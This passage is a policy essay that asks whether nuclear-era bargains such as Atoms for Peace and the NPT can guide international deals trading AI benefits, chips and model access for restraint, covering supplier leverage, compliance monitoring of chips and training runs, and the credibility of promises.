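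A more generous offer can make up for this up to a point. With r at 0.7, the yearly benefit would have to exceed 13.3 to restore compliance, but if the supplier increased it by sending more chips, r or g might rise too. Short-sighted governments are also hard to hold to a deal, because with d at 0.5, even fully revocable access is worth only 20.

The nuclear cases fit this pattern fairly well. Turkey only leased its reactor fuel, so it could have kept little if it had broken its agreement, whereas India could keep running its Canadian reactor on its own uranium.

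The model leaves out a lot. It assumes the supplier notices a violation immediately and ends the benefits in response, but the United States did not do so consistently with India and Pakistan. A rival supplier could replace what the state loses, which has the same effect as a higher r. Chips and models go out of date, so their value to a state that keeps them declines, while the gain from defection could grow sharply if AI offered a military advantage. Sanctions or the threat of force could make a state comply even where the formula predicts it would not. The model also assumes the supplier keeps its own promises.

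### Sharing benefits and sharing power

Recipients have good reason to doubt that assumption. If the United States can switch off a model at any time, a country that gives up its own AI programme in return for access depends on American goodwill. It would be safer with its own chips and model weights, but those are the riskiest things for the supplier to give to a state that might break the agreement.

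This is why the difference between benefit-sharing and power-sharing matters. Benefit-sharing means giving other states money, access or resources without greatly changing the balance of power. Power-sharing means giving them technology or control rights that make them substantially more powerful relative to the giver, such as the weights of a frontier model or a veto over its deployment. The line is blurry, because a payment also shifts power if it is large enough and the giver cannot take it back.

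Benefit-sharing may be enough for a country without a frontier programme, but it probably would not persuade China to stop its own. If the United States later used AI to gain an overwhelming lead, it could break its promises with few consequences, leaving China with nothing in return for its restraint. Treaties and money held in escrow are weak protection against a state that no longer fears any penalty. Offering large benefits for restraint could also encourage countries to speed up their AI programmes so that others will offer them benefits to slow down.

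Suppliers have options between the two extremes. They could share a model that is a generation or two old, a narrow model for medicine, or computing power that can run existing models but not train new ones. These options reduce the damage from a defection but also make the offer less attractive.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, divides the possible benefits into development resources, access to finished systems, and a share of the proceeds. Money is the most flexible for recipients and does not spread dangerous capabilities, but it gives them no influence over the technology. Compute, data and technical training could help them develop their own AI, but with a greater risk of proliferation. Access is relatively easy to arrange, though it needs controls against misuse.

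People also want benefit-sharing for different reasons. Dennis and her co-authors list economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and the geopolitical aims of leading states, which include getting others to follow safety standards. These aims can conflict. Dependence on a supplier makes a recipient more likely to keep its commitments, but advocates of self-determination want to end that dependence. Dennis and her co-authors also warn that powerful states could use it for coercion.

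The market may also spread the benefits without an agreement. In a summary of the report, Clare, Manning and Dennis note that users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open-source models hundreds of millions of times. States that can get good models for free will not accept many conditions in exchange for slightly better ones.

### Coalitions led by democracies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a more openly competitive bargain, which he called an "entente", in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Democracies would use AI to gain "robust military superiority (the stick)" and offer its benefits "(the carrot)" to countries that supported their strategy of promoting democracy (quoted in Corr 2025, *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*). Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace. He argued that even the coalition's adversaries would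 eventually be better off if they accepted the benefits and stopped competing with it.

The entente mostly asks others to stop competing with democracies, while the democracies themselves would scale up AI quickly. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. He believes a race to build systems nobody knows how to control would endanger the winner too.

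Amodei's later version is closer to O'Keefe's. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes that coalition members freely share chips and chipmaking equipment, while denying both to adversaries. They would also spread AI's economic benefits faster, for example by harmonising their rules for approving medicines. In return, members would coordinate policies on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks and reject AI-powered repression. Less democratic countries could join if they met the standards. But recipients can keep the chips they get through free trade, so Amodei has to rely on membership staying attractive.

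In *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, the Toda Peace Institute objects that developing countries appear in the essay only as recipients of benefits the coalition might choose to distribute. Many of them are highly exposed to biological and cyber risks, and the institute doubts they would cooperate with a system that richer countries designed without them.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives the bargain a more formal structure. Its proposed International AI Agency would have the IAEA's dual role, promoting research, access and benefit-sharing while also developing safeguards and monitoring compliance. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, states could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. A registry and random audits would help track the chips after delivery. The condition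 applies to a country's whole system of frontier regulation, much as the NPT covers its whole civilian nuclear programme. A state could still defect with the chips it already had, but it would lose access to newer ones.

### Restraint between the United States and China

Two more recent proposals begin with an agreement between the leading powers. This makes them closer to Eisenhower's original pool, to which both superpowers would have contributed, than to the export programme that followed.

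The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The institute believes that such AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval for those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence.

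The United States and China would each accept these limits because the other did. The benefits are mainly meant to attract other countries, which could receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Reluctant states could face sanctions. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its technological lead and that neither government was worried enough to sign.

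The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a less restrictive proposal, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. It recommends a "Plan A" in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, summarises the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The two governments would track down about 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them to data centres that both could audit. They would then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, pausing in the mid-2030s at about the level of top human experts.

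Other countries would follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth. Alexander calls this "a nice gesture" that is not strictly necessary, because no other country could do much with AI. If he is right, the benefits would do more to make the deal legitimate than to secure restraint. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A is "only half of a deal", because it describes how each side could watch and even destroy the other's compute but barely explains how the two would make decisions together.

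Mutual restraint also depends on how long a country has to respond to cheating, which the simple defection model leaves out. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a pause during which both sides keep adding compute. In his main example, a follower that cheats at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch the leader, but one that cheats two years later would need only 5.74 months. The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. After 18.9 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth, and even if monitoring cost half as much, the deal would last only 31.8 months. Plan A's pause would last five years. The exact timing depends on Gan's assumptions, some of which come from the AI Futures Project's own scenario. Matched safety research or a faster response could extend the agreement.

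| Proposal | What is on offer | Who receives it | Restraint in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | Model access, computing capacity, training, cash | Member states, especially in the Global South | Safety regulation and controls on exports to outsiders |
| Amodei's 2024 entente | Benefits of powerful AI | Countries that support the democratic coalition | An end to competition with democracies |
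| Amodei, 2026 | Chips, chipmaking equipment, faster spread of benefits | Coalition members | Coordinated risk policies, no AI-powered repression, no chips for adversaries |
| Belfield | The right to import advanced chips | States with certified regulation | Regulation and monitoring of frontier AI |
| Scher and colleagues | Restraint by the other power; security and AI infrastructure for other states | The United States and China, then other states | A halt to work towards superintelligence |
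| AI Futures Project | Restraint by the other power; data centres, access and wealth for other states | The United States and China, then other states | A shared limit on AI capabilities |

### What American chip deals ask for

The United States has already used access to chips as a bargaining tool. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which capped the computing power that most countries could import but allowed buyers to obtain more if they met American security requirements. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. It partly resembled O'Keefe's proposal, but its conditions were mainly meant to keep chips and weights out of the wrong hands. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

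It turned instead to individual deals. That same month the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a partnership on AI data centres. According to the White House, the Emirates promised to bring their national security regulations closer to American ones, with strong protections against the diversion of American technology. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia Blackwell chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

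These promises resemble the guarantee in the nuclear agreements of the 1950s that recipients would not pass material on without permission. Neither government announced a limit on how capable or dangerous a model the buyers could train. CSET suggests that the Gulf partnerships could become prototypes for later American deals if they build in transparency, accountability and responsible use. The United States could therefore still add a safety condition, but it has less leverage over chips it has already delivered.

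Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure AI supply chains, has a wider membership. It began in December 2025, and Israel and Qatar joined within 48 hours of each other the following January. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser who supports the project, argues in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) that countries which build on American chips, cloud platforms and models will find switching costly for decades. In the defection model, this dependence lowers r, because chips are worth less to a state that loses the supplier's software and future products. This dependence could support a safety agreement, but so far the United States has mainly used it to build a coalition against supply-chain threats.

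By late June 2026 the group had 24 members, and 35 countries had endorsed a joint statement on AI, according to *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS. In November the United States, India and eight other partners signed a declaration in San Francisco, agreeing to treat the protection of critical technology supply chains as a shared endeavour, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). There are also plans for a $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) questions how the partners will finance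 and monitor them.

Like Chips for Peace, Pax Silica reflects a wish to spread AI's benefits, in this case to the Trump administration's partner countries. But the administration sees AI as a driver of economic growth rather than a technology to constrain. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who organised the group, said in June that "there's no ceiling to technology", whereas Plan A depends on the United States and China agreeing on a ceiling.

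## Does the comparison with nuclear technology hold?

A benefits-for-restraint bargain for AI might work even if Atoms for Peace had never happened. But anyone who cites the nuclear case as evidence for such a bargain is relying on five premises:

1. The countries offering the bargain control an input that others need.
2. Suppliers can separate safe uses from dangerous ones.
3. Inspectors can check whether a state is keeping to its limits.
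4. The giver's promises are credible, and it also accepts limits on itself.
5. Recipients would rather have the benefits than a capability of their own.

### Control of a scarce input

Few plants make the material for nuclear bombs, and the nearest equivalent to that material in AI is the advanced chip. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) argues that governments can regulate AI by controlling access to the chips that train the most advanced models.

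AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the comparison. It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel that works only while its members control something others can't get elsewhere. It argues that chips don't meet this condition because people smuggle them, Chinese firms have strong incentives to learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Trained models are software, so people can also copy them.

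The evidence on chips is mixed. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Chinese-made chips are still far from replacing foreign ones at scale. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest data centre.

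Falling costs are a more serious problem. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did it for 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop. The amount of fissile material in a bomb has never fallen nearly that fast.

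Those figures are for running models, but training also takes less computing than many people had assumed. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that algorithmic progress divides the computing needed for a given capability by between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, a model that now needs 10²⁶ operations would fall under the 10²⁴ limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in a little over four years at the slow end, or a little over one year at the fast end. This is why the draft treaty restricts research as well as chips.

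The AI Futures Project's Plan A is more exposed to this problem. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes that the plan treats publishing better algorithms as safe because governments would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier training needs less computing than the planners thought, smaller unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Another user replied that Kaplan wrote only of "most" models, so the strongest ones may have used more computing.

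A country can also skip training and download a model. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, reports that American startups and large companies are adopting Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. Some of these models are dangerous. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites an American developer's finding that the Chinese company Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyber exploits on its own. It did this about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

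Even so, chips give their suppliers a lot of leverage. Chip production is still extremely concentrated, as Barnett notes, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, and demand for running models seems to be growing much faster than supply. A country that wants a lot of AI will need a lot of chips for some time.

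The premise therefore holds better for the benefits than for the restraint. The United States and its allies can offer or withhold large amounts of computing power, but they can't keep a particular dangerous capability scarce for long. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

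### Separating safe from dangerous uses

With uranium, inspectors have a number to check, the level of enrichment. Hatz and her co-author argue that AI has no obvious "weapons-grade" equivalent.

Suppose the United States offers a general-purpose model to another country's health ministry. Doctors use it to suggest diagnoses, and engineers use it to find and repair security flaws in hospital software. Someone who wants to shut down a hospital needs to find the same flaws. A nuclear supplier can export reactor fuel and keep bomb-grade uranium at home, but an AI supplier cannot export a model that finds flaws only for engineers who will repair them.

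A supplier that runs an AI model on its own computers can refuse suspicious requests, check who is asking and limit the number of requests. An attacker may still get through by posing as an engineer. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends combining such controls with compute thresholds, because an adversary would find several layers harder to evade than export controls alone. If a ministry holds the weights, the supplier has no such control, and the House Homeland Security Committee estimates that anyone could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars of computing.

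Hatz and her co-author suggest drawing the line at capabilities, through if-then commitments. Carnegie Endowment's *If-then commitments for AI risk reduction* (2024) describes these as promises that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, particular safeguards must be in place. In the hospital example, a test showing that the model can build complete exploits would trigger the safeguards for the whole model, including its medical uses. The ministry might then have to use the model as a hosted service instead of holding the weights. This approach is workable, but it classifies whole models rather than individual uses. As general models improve, more of the benefits will come from systems above the threshold.

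A threshold also needs a reliable measurement. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reports that several laboratories added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models would help novices develop chemical or biological weapons. That is a sensible reason for caution, but failing to rule out a risk is much less precise than measuring uranium enrichment.

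In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss, which is closer to a single number. It measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan finds it an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A laboratory could therefore stay within the limit and still make its model much better at cyberattacks.

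AI Frontiers also points out that it is hard to say when a state has broken an AI agreement, because a slightly better model usually gives only a slight advantage, whereas even one old nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world. The commentary allows that superintelligence might be an exception, and Scher and colleagues build their treaty around that possibility. They draw the line between current systems and much more capable ones. This is easier to apply than a line between medical uses and cyberattacks, but it leaves the dangers of existing models to other policies.

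### Checking compliance

Fissile materials have measurable signatures, and inspectors can find tiny traces of them. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) conclude that safeguards like the IAEA's would not work for AI, which is mainly software. They are right about model weights. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, and Barnett argues that a state could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model, even if it had.

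Chips are physical objects, which makes them easier to track than model weights. Researchers covered by Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, point out that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. But training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Inspectors could register the chips there, follow new ones from the factory and monitor how they are used. Barnett expects more trouble with chips already sold, smuggled chips that appear in no records, and military data centres that governments will not open. Policing a model's use is also much harder than policing its training, because a model that took thousands of chips to train can run on a few.

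Some of the checking could happen inside the chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, propose adding a security processor that can prove how a chip has been used or stop it from breaking agreed rules. States would suspect one another of building in back doors, so two rival blocs could each supply a processor for the same device, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs disagreed. They suggest that this duplication might raise the extra cost from about 5% to 10%. Small amounts of unregistered computing power would remain outside the system, but they think this is tolerable because the most powerful models need far more.

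Research is harder to monitor than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the equivalent of fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Most of the 28 verification methods he lists therefore deal with people and organisations, and several have precedents. The US nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention may interview staff, and member states may demand short-notice inspections of any site, though none has done so.

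Scher guesses that a ban would reduce frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. Perhaps tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, which is few enough to watch. This advantage disappears if AI systems take over the research, since anyone with a copy of such a system can run it in secret.

Nuclear inspection was never perfect either, and the IAEA missed Iraq's weapons programme in the late 1980s. It is fair to hold AI monitoring to the same standard, and monitoring of very large training runs could plausibly meet it. Mauricio Baker, whose work Hatz reviews, reaches a similar conclusion, but says governments would need to focus on hardware and develop the methods in advance. Nobody has a comparable method for monitoring copied weights or small experiments.

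### Whether the giver keeps its word

Atoms for Peace is a poor precedent for self-restraint, because the United States was rapidly building up its own arsenal at the time. The NPT is a better one. In a 2025 study that Hatz discusses, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop further proliferation. They think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers have a similar understanding of what stability would mean.

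That understanding partly depends on whether governments believe in the danger. Hiroshima had shown everyone what a nuclear weapon could do. Experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) described the risks of AI as uncertain, changing and spread across military and civilian life. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, is more optimistic, partly because leading AI figures from both the United States and China have signed a statement that ranks the risk alongside nuclear war. But scientists and company executives can sign a statement without committing their governments to anything.

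Private companies also control AI more than they controlled nuclear technology in the 1950s, when a federal commission owned the reactor fuel that it leased abroad. An American promise to limit frontier AI is worth little unless the companies are legally bound by it. So far they have mostly offered to limit themselves. Pachocki proposed that each laboratory adopt common limits and cross them only when it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures.

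Publishing this information helps a company's competitors. OpenAI acknowledged that its figures give them a clearer picture of its position, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Accepting this disadvantage makes the offer more believable, but a company can drop a voluntary limit when its circumstances change, and a foreign government could do little about it. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies observes that the industry has often stopped short of restricting its own commercially valuable models. China would have good reason to want a law or treaty instead of a voluntary limit.

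Even a treaty might not hold if one side became powerful enough to ignore it. Finke expects great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Reputation matters most to a country that gains from trading with others, and he is unsure whether a state with advanced AI still would. International agreements also commonly let members withdraw, and Finke recommends four months' notice, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so if the United States withdrew, China would have less warning than it would need to catch up.

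A leading state could make its promise more credible by giving up some control while its rivals still have bargaining power. Finke mentions proposals in which signatories would hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and could stop one another's development. Aarne and Petrie consider building guarantees about sovereignty and the balance of power into chips. Under either approach, the United States would have to let foreign governments restrict American data centres, which goes well beyond what it offered in the 1950s. Proposals that offer other countries only money or model access do not include this kind of power-sharing.

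### What recipients want

O'Keefe acknowledges disappointment with IAEA assistance, and *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) finds that benefit-sharing has fallen short in other fields too. For example, poorer countries provide genetic resources for medical research but usually do not benefit from the resulting products.

Wiaterek and Snoeij argue that many of these governments want control over AI and an AI economy of their own, and that benefit-sharing may just make them dependent. They suggest that India, with its huge market, could demand both access to frontier systems and the means to develop them at home. The premise requires countries to accept the benefits in place of the capability, but a country bargaining on those terms wants both. Hatz notes a similar complaint about "clubs" of technologically advanced states, which critics also made about the nuclear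 regime.

Most countries, however, cannot afford a frontier programme. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Most governments can realistically choose only between suppliers, or between renting a model and downloading one.

China makes the second option attractive. According to a House Homeland Security Committee report, its State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and state support helps Chinese developers offer models at prices that American companies struggle to match. The Republican chairmen behind the report regard this as a plan to create lasting dependence on China. They have a political interest in saying so, but they cite Chinese researchers who describe the approach similarly. However, some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate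 separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models.

Recipients therefore have reason to distrust both suppliers. But a country that can download a capable model without promising anything will want much more from Washington before it accepts limits, much as India held out for a reactor without inspections. The premise is plausible for small countries that need large amounts of computing power, but it is weakest for China, whose restraint matters most.

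### Which forms of sharing a supplier can take back

The nuclear record suggests judging each form of AI sharing by what a recipient could still do after breaking the agreement.

| What the supplier shares | Nearest nuclear equivalent | What the recipient keeps after a break |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model on the supplier's computers | Leased fuel that goes back to the supplier | What it has already learned or produced |
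| Chips that need a renewable licence | A power reactor that needs imported enriched fuel | Hardware that stops working unless it can defeat the lock |
| Ordinary chips | A heavy-water reactor that runs on local uranium | Working chips, until they wear out |
| Model weights | A weapon design, though weights work immediately | A permanent copy |
| Chipmaking equipment | An enrichment plant | Some ability to make its own chips |
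| Training for researchers | Courses for reactor scientists | The knowledge |

Hosted access is the easiest to withdraw, but while the agreement lasts, a recipient can misuse it or train its own model on the hosted model's answers. The House Homeland Security Committee cites federal findings that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to train their models on answers from American ones. A data centre on the recipient's territory is riskier even if the supplier operates it, because the host government could seize the chips.

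Ordinary chips could become more dangerous after delivery. India's reactor made plutonium at a roughly constant rate, but better algorithms let the same chips train or run more capable models each year, even as the chips lose value compared with newer ones. A supplier that judges a shipment harmless based on today's software may be underestimating what the chips will be able to do in three years.

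Enrichment and reprocessing technology did the most damage in the nuclear case, so chipmaking equipment should be shared more cautiously than in Amodei's 2026 proposal, which would share it freely within a coalition. A chip factory is harder to run alone than an enrichment plant because it depends on many specialised suppliers. But a member that learned to do without those suppliers would no longer need the coalition's chips, and the United States would lose the leverage the agreement depended on.

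### What the differences can teach

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and she thinks critics who list the differences overlook much of why researchers make the comparison. Researchers also use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to learn from failures and to take ambitious proposals seriously. They can learn even from finding that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. For instance, software is hard to inspect, so several of them have concentrated on chips.

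This is a good defence of studying the nuclear case, but it helps the proposals less, because Hatz accepts that transferring a policy directly would require close similarity. O'Keefe and others can learn from the failures of Atoms for Peace what to avoid, such as handing over equipment that a recipient can use without the supplier, but those failures are not evidence that states would accept limits on AI in return for benefits.

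The differences help show where a nuclear-style agreement might work. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests that one could suit AI that poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. The largest training runs fit this description fairly well, if governments accept that the risks are serious. A bargain that limited those runs in both the United States and China, and gave other countries hosted access in return, would apply the nuclear model where the comparison is stronger.

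A downloadable model that can build cyber exploits meets only the first of Vermeer's conditions. For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, he recommends looking at the governance of genetic engineering instead.
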